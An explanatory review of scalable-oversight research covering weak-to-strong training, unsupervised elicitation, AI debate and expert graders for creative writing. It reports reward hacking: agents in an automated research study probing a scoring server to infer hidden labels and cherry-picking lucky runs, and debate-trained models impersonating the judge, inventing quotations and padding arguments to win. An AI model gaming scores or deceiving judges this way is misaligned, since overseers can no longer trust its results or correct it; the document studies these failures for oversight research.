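Burns and colleagues say their set-up may be easier than supervising a model that surpasses people. One of their two reasons is that a future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes. The students in the experiments had no such practice at imitating small language models. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, but this is encouraging only if human mistakes are equally hard to copy.

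The other difference is that the students had probably already seen many of the tasks in training, for example in online discussions of simple science questions. Knowledge beyond the human level would not appear in the training text like this, and may be harder to bring out. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier to supervise a newer vision model pretrained without labels, and the student still did much better than its teacher.

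### Nine AI agents search for a better method

PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, so the search for a better training method is itself a checkable task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do this search. The researchers chose a very small teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a student about eight times larger, Qwen3-4B-Base. Each training run took less than two hours.

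They built three testbeds in which the student chose between two labels. The tasks were to pick the better of two chat replies, to decide whether a mathematical solution was correct, and to do the same for a program. In each testbed, some test examples resembled the training data, and others came from elsewhere or were harder. For mathematics, this second group came from a well-known American competition.

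Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat data, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The agents devised their own methods, trained models, shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that held the labels and returned a PGR. Their best method reached 0.97.

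The human figure measures how far careful tuning could take existing methods, so it does not establish what people could have invented with as much time and as many scores. The agents also benefited from some human guidance, since the researchers started each one in a different, loosely described direction. Without these starting directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human figure, according to Anthropic's companion article *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

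The researchers ran the search on chat preferences because, in mathematics and coding, the agents had found ways to raise PGR without using the weak teacher or what the student knew. In mathematics, the most frequent answer to a problem was often the right one, so an agent could label solutions by counting answers. In coding, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. They also worked out which programs came from the same language model, then used the fact that some models' programs were correct more often than others'.

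Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent such shortcuts, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. The shortcuts also worked on the separate test examples, so those did not reveal the problem. The problem comes partly from the design of the experiment, because a task with a definite answer can often be solved in several ways, and a capable agent can use one that bypasses the supervision under study. Researchers can hide the answer key, but on a coding task an agent with a computer can rebuild much of it.

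Chat preferences offer fewer routes of this kind, but the agents found that the scoring could reveal correct labels. An agent could change one prediction, resubmit the whole set, and infer the correct label for that example from whether PGR rose or fell. Agents did this for the examples they were least sure of. Other agents trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions and kept the one that happened to score best. Limiting submissions suppressed this behaviour only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours. None of the researchers had predicted these cheats, though Anthropic reports that they detected and disqualified them.

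Even if the server was used honestly, the winning method's 0.97 will be partly luck that a new dataset would not repeat, because ideas were chosen by their test scores over hundreds of hours. Better evidence comes from mathematics and coding, which the researchers had kept out of the main search. They applied two of the best methods from chat to these domains, adjusting only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding result was about double what tuned existing methods achieved. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgments, which were much less accurate for programs than for mathematics.

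### Why the production test failed

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system and data that compares replies by helpfulness. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which is within the noise.

The method corrects the weak teacher's labels before the student trains on them. It first asks the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how often the teacher errs on examples of different kinds, and combines the two opinions by Bayes' rule. If the teacher has chosen reply A, the corrected odds are:

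odds that B is better = model's odds for B × (chance the teacher picks A when B is better / chance the teacher picks A when A is better)

If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the fraction in brackets is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. When the strong model gives B a 90% chance of being better, the odds for B are 9 to 1 before correction and about 3.9 to 1 after, so the label changes from A to B. At 55%, the corrected odds are about 0.5 to 1, so the teacher's label stands. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its predictions are then used to help correct them again. This cycle runs twice.

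On the production data, the strong model's preferences were like the 55% case, so close to even that they could not usefully correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences poorly, because the model had to answer "A" or "B" immediately. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by letting the model reason first. They also conclude, more generally, that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data on which the agents developed them. Here, the methods relied on the strong model having firm and fairly accurate preferences about the replies.

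The trial tested only one method. Anthropic's article describes it as the agents' most effective, but according to the study it scored 0.78 in the small experiment, where the best method scored 0.97. How the 0.97 method would perform in production is therefore unknown.

Evidence from reinforcement learning also suggests that such results depend on the student model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested models with scarce examples, noisy rewards and rewards the models generated themselves. Whether a model learned anything general depended heavily on its earlier training. Some models quickly reached high rewards by memorizing answers, and the reasoning they wrote did not support those answers. Training them first on worked examples of explicit reasoning restored their ability to generalize, while running reinforcement learning longer was unlikely to help. A researcher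 who compares methods on one student may therefore get a ranking that holds only for models with similar earlier training.

### When the data are less tidy

Most datasets for these experiments are unusually clean. About half of the candidate answers are right, every question has an answer, and no other property of the examples stands out more than correctness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that each lack one of these features.

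The experiments tested methods that, like weak-to-strong training, try to draw out what a model already knows. Unsupervised elicitation uses no correct labels. One such method, contrast-consistent search, looks inside the model for a signal that gives confident and opposite readings when a statement is marked true and when it is marked false. Easy-to-hard generalization trains the model on simple labelled statements, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it will apply the same notion of truth to harder ones.

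The first datasets contained a distraction. Adding a professor's opinion that agreed at random with a right or wrong solution to arithmetic word problems lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, odd punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In a test with real political statements, the researchers prompted the model to judge whether each statement was factually correct. But the labels from every method except one kind of ensemble, which pools many signals from inside the model, matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods seemed to find whatever distinction was most prominent in the model, even when the prompt specified a different one.

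Training on unequal numbers of good and bad examples could also hurt performance. Someone who wants to detect malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless ones to train on. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only easy-to-hard generalization exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but 0.67 with one of 8 billion. On arithmetic, however, some methods did as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions.

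The remaining test mixed arithmetic with questions that have no correct answer. Half of the examples were solutions to word problems. The other half were political value judgments, for instance that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions a very high truth score, incorrect solutions a very low one, and political claims something in the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured this with the arithmetic examples' share of the overall spread in scores:

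relative confidence = (½ × variance of arithmetic scores) / variance of all scores

If correct arithmetic solutions score +1, incorrect ones −1 and every political claim 0, the ratio is 1. If half the political claims instead score +1 and the rest −1, the ratio falls to 0.5, because the scores are as extreme for political claims as for arithmetic. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a ratio below 0.6, though some ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time.

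In the version of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* on Anthropic's research blog, Canavan and colleagues report that methods were often at least as confident about the political claims as about arithmetic. One method, which repeatedly labels examples with the help of its own earlier labels, ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

A low ratio can have causes other than overconfidence. Arithmetic solutions look very different from political opinions, and some methods simply learned to separate the two, which also lowers the ratio. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic in this respect. But a comparison method trained with the correct labels, and made to give political claims a middling score, did well, so the model contained the information needed to treat the two kinds of question differently. The methods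 without such labels failed to use that information.

This failure matters for a target such as career advice, which mixes facts about salaries with judgments about how much to value job security. An ordinary hidden-answer experiment includes only questions that have answers, so a method's score doesn't drop if it presents value judgments as facts. Two methods could therefore get the same PGR even if only one can distinguish value judgments from facts.

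Canavan and colleagues tried combining unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard training, and pooling the results of many different signals. Both sometimes helped, but not reliably. They warn that clean arithmetic and standard preference data probably make such methods look better than they would be in practice.

They did not test weak-to-strong training, so their results do not directly contradict the high scores in the automated study. There is some overlap, though, because one of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, starts with contrast-consistent search and uses it to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. Its score on chat preferences gives little reason to expect it to work when there is a prominent distraction or when the question is one of values.

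### The design against the six criteria

Researchers can easily obtain a withheld reference judgment by hiding an answer key, but they have to keep it hidden while they develop methods as well as while they train models. Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct answers many times during development, so they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language datasets until the end. This precaution matters more when agents can request a new score at any time, as the automated study shows.

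The design's main weakness is that its supervisors may not make the right kind of mistake. A small model makes mistakes because it lacks ability, while a person may make them because an answer is fluent or flattering. Sandwiching uses real human mistakes but is slow and expensive. As a compromise, Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether schoolchildren supervising a strong model would give similar results.

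The teacher's mistakes are also fixed before the student starts to learn, whereas in reinforcement learning a model can find new ones as it trains. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but did not train an assistant against them, so we cannot tell from their PGR figures whether the gains would persist under reinforcement learning.

Researchers can make the gap between teacher and student as wide as they like, which makes differences between methods easy to see. Wen and colleagues chose their pair of models partly for this reason. But results from two small models with a wide gap may not carry over to a large production model, where the method's effect was too small to measure.

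Shortcuts are a serious problem on mathematics and code, and less so on preferences. Researchers therefore face a trade-off, because the answers that are hardest to recover by other means are also the most open to dispute.

PGR offers some protection against mistaking general progress for better supervision, since a stronger student raises the ceiling as well as the result. But PGR can still depend on the student's size. In the work by Burns and colleagues, larger students had higher PGR on language questions and lower PGR on chess.

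The automated study tested whether its results held elsewhere in four small transfer experiments, three of which succeeded, and one production trial, which showed no measurable gain. In all five tests, a model judged existing material. A target domain such as career advice requires a model to write something new, and a model that can pick the better of two replies may be unable to write a good one. To test this, researchers would have to train a second model using the improved judge as the reward, then have someone they trust evaluate what that model writes.

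## Debate with a less informed judge

A person with less knowledge than a model may still be able to judge its answer if an equally capable model argues against it. Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems this way in 2018. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers, a human judge picks one, and the winner earns the reward. They assumed that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

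To test debate, researchers hide an answer key from the judge and choose questions the judge would do badly on alone. They usually ask about a text that only the debaters have read.

### One debate, step by step

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as debaters in their main experiment. They recruited 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and were about science fiction stories that averaged roughly 28,000 characters.

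The judge sees a question about a story and two answers, one of them correct, and states how likely each is. Judges can't read the story, and they nearly always start close to 50–50. The two debaters can read it, and each defends one answer. They write opening statements at the same time, then take turns responding to each other and to the judge. Each turn can have up to 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotations. The software highlights text copied exactly from the story, so the judge knows it is genuine. After each round the judge revises the probabilities and either continues or stops, and learns the correct answer only after stopping.

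Judges try to maximize this score:

judge's score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds

A judge who stops at 50% scores −1. A judge who takes two extra rounds to reach 90% confidence in an answer scores about −0.25 if it is correct and about −3.4 if it is wrong. This scoring rewards judges for reporting their real confidence, and the penalty for extra rounds discourages them from extracting the whole story piece by piece. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their side.

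Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time and may write twice as much per turn as a debater, which keeps the amount of text per round equal. They meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a model can learn to sound right to people who cannot check it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. But ordinary assistants are not wrong half the time, so consultancy is a fairly easy baseline for debate to beat. The judge's accuracy without help is a more demanding baseline.

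Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), against an estimated ceiling of 92.5%. On average, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater overlooked useful evidence. More skilled debaters should overlook such evidence less often, whereas more skilled advisers would hide evidence better.

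With GPT-4 as the debater and adviser, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 quoted the stories poorly and was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it advised the wrong answer and 74% when it advised the correct one.

### Making the debaters more persuasive

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models on the same kind of question. Their debater wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge.

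| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge with the whole story | 92.5% | about 89% or more (estimate) |

These accuracies also indicate how well honesty would pay if researchers used the judge's decisions as a reward. Because each side is correct half the time, simple arithmetic gives:

advantage of honesty = honest side's win rate − dishonest side's win rate = 2 × accuracy − 1

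With the model judge, an adviser wins only 8 percentage points more often when defending the truth, while a debater wins 52 points more often. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) compare oversight methods using a related quantity, the agent score difference, which measures how much a method favours truth-telling over deception. They argue that the usual debate experiments do not extend to other methods, and propose this measure as a common standard.

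Khan and colleagues also compared 20 debaters of different strengths. The more persuasive the debaters were, the more often the judge found the right answer. With more persuasive advisers, the judge found it less often, since selecting for persuasiveness helped the dishonest advisers more. This supports the idea behind debate, but Khan and colleagues only selected debaters for persuasive arguments and did not train them over many thousands of steps to find a judge's weaknesses.

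Persuasiveness can also increase for reasons unrelated to truth, such as length. Model judges tend to favour longer arguments, so Khan and colleagues imposed strict word limits. Extra rounds of debate made weaker model judges less accurate. The judge's accuracy can also be a misleading measure, because models trained to be honest sometimes concede when told to defend a false answer. If they always conceded, the judge would be 100% accurate without ever hearing a competent argument for a false answer. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend optimising debaters for their win rate across both sides rather than for the judge's accuracy.

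### What the hidden story contributes

The judge gets help from software that verifies quotations. Khan and colleagues found that their model judge was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, less accurate when it saw both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only the arguments. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having two motivated readers search the story for the judge. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot.

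Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how much the result depends on hiding text from the judge. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same material as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat the judge answering alone on the three tasks with a hidden article, but had little or no advantage on the others. Letting the judge read the article worked better than debate.

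In another version of the experiment, the model chose which answer to defend, as it would in ordinary use. When it argued alone, it was equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, so rewarding it for persuading the judge could reinforce its mistakes. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

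Hiding a text is still a reasonable first way to simulate a gap in ability. A language model has been trained on far more text than its supervisor could read, and the evidence on a difficult question, like a story, may be too long to fit into a debate. Hiding the text also makes the judge rely on the debaters. A judge who can solve the problem alone may ignore them, and then we would learn little about debate. Khan and colleagues also had a practical reason. They had tried an ability gap, with Claude 2 judging arguments by GPT-4, and found no improvement, which they suspected was because Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments. With hidden text, they could use the strongest available model as the judge.

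The comparison fails when the judge would not understand the decisive evidence. Someone who has never read a story can usually recognize a sentence that settles a question about its plot, but someone who cannot follow a proof may read the faulty line without noticing the error.

### Debates in which the judge sees everything

More capable models have made it easier to study this second kind of gap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and visual logic problems. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the full problem and solution.

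Adding the critic improved the judge's performance by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The scale gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. The critic helped when it could tell right from wrong solutions better than the judge, and when the judge checked its objections instead of summarizing them. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single independent critique may be enough. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs cannot establish a general rule, particularly because the critic helped in the most capable pairs.

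Unlike someone new to a story, a person seeking advice may also have prior opinions about the subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of their human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge answered a specific question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

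Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028), while with a single adviser it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started unusually low, and the nine-point difference in final accuracy, between groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, could easily be chance. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers after the debate, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate with one another brought no further gain.

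Results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. Models instructed to hold a false belief may therefore be poor substitutes for people who actually hold one.

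*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports more encouraging results for model judges. On contested factual claims, debate beat consultancy with every type of judge tested, by as much as 19 percentage points. After debate, two model judges without assigned personalities were right about 70% of the time, similar to the human judges' accuracy. These claims resemble public controversies more than questions about a story do, but their correct answers are still known.

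### Training models to win

These experiments all measure the judge's accuracy, whereas the original proposal was to train the debaters. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by a member of the New York University team, describes an early attempt to do so on the hidden-story task. Arnesen and colleagues trained a Llama model by having it debate itself, and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. They found no such improvement when they trained for consultancy.

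Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, then used reinforcement learning on competition-style mathematics, where the judge sees the whole solution. They trained one model both as a solver, which wrote a solution, and as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge, a weaker model that stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. For example, if six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

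Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines (the performance gap recovered, or PGR), although the gap was less than five points.

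The stability matters more than the two extra points, because on a task without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. Some of the stability may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. Both changes could delay cheating as well as progress.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think models trained to debate will fool the judge unless something restrains them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, though the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss,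 solutions improved while the critic learned to make spurious objections.

In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that was. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Evidently, a model can recognize a correct answer but be unable to persuade a weaker judge of it. Hidden-story experiments are less likely to reveal this problem because a good quotation is often enough to persuade the judge.

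### Arguments that neither side can refute

Barnes and Christiano found a more serious difficulty in 2020, when they had people debate counterintuitive physics questions. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long that neither side knew where the mistake was, even though both knew there was one. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose one debater claims a dam will hold and supports this with 50 calculations, one of which is wrong. The opponent knows from similar dams that the claim is false but cannot find the error. If the opponent challenges one calculation at random, there is a 98% chance that it is sound and the objection fails. A correct 50-step argument would also withstand such a challenge, so the judge has no good way to tell the two arguments apart.

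Michael and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates. This is limited reassurance, because the debates were about stories, and a short passage can often settle a question about a story. They also hope that judges will recognize when an argument is too complicated to evaluate and report low confidence. But judges in their experiment were overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90% sure.

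In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate as a theoretical remedy. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The estimator can then express doubt about the argument without identifying the faulty step. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this design from the simpler critiques they tested, so their results are not evidence that prover-estimator debate works in practice.

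Debate faces another difficulty on many practical questions, where the answer depends on how many pieces of uncertain evidence combine. Suppose each of ten reports, taken alone, would double the odds that a treatment works. Ten independent reports would together multiply the odds by 1,024, but ten that analyse the same patients in the same way may do little more than double them. Each report could hold up in a debate about its own merits, and the judge could still become far too confident in the treatment by assuming the reports are independent.

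Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to recombine correlated evidence. In the original scheme, a claim rests on a deductive argument, and one faulty step is enough to reject it. An argument from correlated evidence may have no faulty step. A debater can point out that the reports share patients, but someone still has to estimate how much this matters, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up the question remains useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but it is unknown whether they usually are.

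### The hidden story as a proxy domain

Debate is a training method, and answering questions about a hidden story is a proxy domain for testing it. Researchers could use the same stories to test another method, such as a single critique, or test debate in another domain. Debate's success on the stories therefore doesn't show whether they are a good proxy for a target task.

The stories provide a reference judgment that is easy to withhold, although debaters in the first experiment considered about 13% of the official answers arguable or wrong. The stories also leave plenty of room to compare methods, because Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 48% alone and 92.5% with the full text, a far wider gap than in the mathematics experiment.

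The judges' mistakes are less realistic. A judge who has not read a story knows that something is missing and usually starts without an opinion, while someone judging medical or career advice may already have a firm one. The work on prior beliefs comes closer to the second case, but its effects are smaller and noisier.

Verified quotations are the main shortcut, because a method can succeed by finding passages without making anyone better at evaluating arguments. A model judge might also remember a story from its training, though its score of 48% on its own suggests it did not.

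General progress also raises scores, because stronger debaters and stronger judges both improve accuracy. According to Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues accounted for this in 2025 by comparing four oversight games at equal gaps in skill. Debate had the highest success rate, but the rate fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger.

The nine-task study provides some direct evidence on whether results from tasks with hidden texts predict results on other tasks, because it included both kinds. Debate's advantage over a single adviser carried over to the tasks without hidden text, but its advantage over the judge alone mostly did not. A developer deciding whether to use debate needs to know how it compares with the judge alone.

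### Debating a question with no answer key

Suppose two models debate whether someone should leave a secure job to start a business, and a judge sides with the one in favour. This shows that the judge found its case stronger than its opponent's. If the same position kept winning after the models swapped sides, and against opponents trained to attack it, the result would be more likely to reflect the position itself rather than either model's skill. It would also suggest that the position has no obvious flaw that these opponents could explain to this judge.

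Winning the debate would not show that the advice is good. The judge may find ambition more appealing than caution, and every opponent may have missed the same risk. Some of the relevant knowledge may also be hard to put into an argument. Michael and colleagues give the example of expert intuition, which can rest on patterns learned from many cases that no short quotation would convey, so an experienced adviser with a sound hunch could lose to a fluent opponent.

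Training on such verdicts is even riskier, because the models could learn to win by manipulation. When asked about this, the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* replied that the opposing debater has to point out the manipulation, and that judges can enforce rules of good faith. That may work against a false claim about how many new businesses fail. But if a debater appeals to the judge's wish for independence, it is less clear what the opponent should expose, since that wish may be a good reason to leave.

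The same talk argues that being truthful is not enough for a model to tell people what they ought to do. People value different things, so a debater has to know whose decision it is before it can tell which arguments are relevant. If the judge is someone else, they may have only that person's stated request to go on. Even the person deciding may want something now that they would reject after more thought, and no debate tested so far has had a reference judgment of what they would want after that thought.

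## Creative writing judged by experts, readers and models

Writing fiction has no correct answer that researchers could hide from a supervisor, so it is more like giving career advice than solving a mathematics problem. It is also convenient to study because a model can write a thousand-word story in seconds, a judge can assess it in minutes, and some people, such as editors and graduates of writing programmes, have recognized expertise.

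Researchers still need a reference judgment. Some ask expert writers to compare texts, some count ordinary readers' votes, and some use a strong language model's scores. Others take published work by good authors and assume it is better than what a model would write in its place. These references can disagree, so a finding about creative writing depends on which one the researchers chose.

### Learning an expert's taste from a few thousand critiques

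Ye and Benton, who study how to train on scarce expert feedback, used a strong model in place of a human expert. In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories on suggested topics, and Claude Opus 4.1 judged them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, which Claude Opus 4.5 judged. The judge wrote a detailed critique of each piece and then scored it from 0 to 100.

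Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 of them. To save most of these, Ye and Benton trained the model against a cheap grader, which was the same small model with a grading prompt. In the basic version they consulted the expert in a loop:

1. Collect expert critiques of the model's current writing and use them to improve the cheap grader.
2. Train the model against the cheap grader for 50 steps.
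3. Ask the expert to score about 100 new pieces.
4. If the expert's scores have not clearly fallen, continue training. If they have, stop and return to step 1.

The critiques have to be fresh because training changes what the model writes, and a grader that has seen only early stories may miss the faults of later ones. Ye and Benton checked this by rerunning the story training from the beginning with graders from different rounds. Graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole performance gap, but the first-round grader did not.

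The table shows the share of the gap each kind of grader recovered and how many fewer expert scores it needed than direct training.

| Cheap grader | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 8% | 39% |
| Given rubrics based on expert critiques | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer expert critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
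| Fine-tuned on more expert critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The figures for the unaided grader overstate its performance, because Ye and Benton used the expert's scores to find the last checkpoint before over-optimization began.

A strong model wrote each rubric by studying ten pieces, along with critiques from the expert and the cheap grader, to find what the grader had missed. On stories, almost all of the benefit came from the first rubric rather than later revisions. On research plans, the grader did no better with rubrics than without them. Showing the grader a few complete examples of expert grading helped little in either setting, unless each story prompt had its own examples.

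Fine-tuning, which adjusts the grader's own parameters, worked much better. The grader learned to reproduce the expert's critiques as well as the scores, and the critiques were essential. On stories, a grader trained only to predict the scores led to over-optimization within 200 steps in every round, while a grader trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. This is useful because a human editor may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to score it out of 100.

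Even with these savings, the expert still has a lot of work to do. The lightest fine-tuning on stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each round. If a human editor spent 15 minutes on each story, the first batch would take 750 hours.

Ye and Benton also asked whether agreement between the grader and the expert predicts success. If training simply makes the pieces that the grader favours more likely, then approximately:

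change in expert score ≈ step size × average of (expert score × grader's advantage)

By this formula, any positive correlation between the two sets of scores should produce some improvement. But the expert's scores sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive, even though the formula overwhelmingly predicted gains. Ye and Benton suggest that faults such as incoherence and excessive length can make quality collapse suddenly. Choosing the grader that agreed more closely with the expert usually helped, but a grader that agreed with the expert before training could still become unreliable during it.

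In both settings the expert is a Claude model, so the percentages measure how well a method satisfies a model's preferences. The researchers also shaped those preferences by prompting Opus 4.1 to insist on logical coherence and to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings. They did not ask people whether the stories had improved, and they acknowledge that a model is a simplification of real expert preferences. In the research setting, the writer, the grader and the expert all came from the same developer. Shared preferences may help explain why the unaided grader did so much better there, but Haiku 4.5 is also more capable than Qwen3-8B, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

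### Expert and general readers

If people judge the writing instead of a model, researchers must choose which people to ask. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgements of 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programmes with those of 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups read pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words, one by an MFA-trained writer and one by an AI model, without knowing which was which. Each excerpt imitated one of 50 acclaimed authors. The models first worked from instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors.

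| Share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI excerpt | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, likeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, likeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

(The percentages for prompted models are conversions of the study's odds ratios.)

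General readers preferred the prompted models' writing to that of trained writers, but expert readers preferred the trained writers by a wide margin. Both groups found the models much more competitive after fine-tuning. The choice of readers therefore mattered more for comparing prompted models with people than for comparing prompting with fine-tuning.

The general readers also disagreed with one another. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the writing quality of prompted models, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. The general readers still had a statistically very clear average preference for AI text. A large group can have a stable average preference even when its members hardly agree, but that average measures popularity and may not describe any particular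 reader.

The experts were partly reacting against a recognizable machine style. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those the detector scored as more obviously artificial, and features such as the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. The experts may have marked excerpts down for bad prose or because they guessed that a machine wrote them. Princeton CDH (2025), the university's digital humanities centre, describes an experiment showing that such guesses could matter. When researchers switched the labels "human" and "AI" on stylistic rewrites, 556 people and a panel of language models rated the same text differently. Even without labels, an experienced reader can still guess from the clichés.

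*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar division in earlier research. Average readers favored AI writing in two studies, while literary experts favored human writing in two others. The studies also used different models and human writers, so the type of reader may not explain the whole difference. In the paper's own analysis, a group of mostly lay readers prioritized readable sentences and varied vocabulary.

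### Using readers' votes

Votes are much cheaper to collect than expert comparisons. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used upvotes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts. It paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better.

Votes also depend on how long a story has been online and how many people saw it. Fein and colleagues therefore dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with similar totals. They kept a pair only if the winning story appeared after the losing one, so that it could not have won by having more time to collect votes. In the remaining pairs, the longer story won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and about 44,000 for training.

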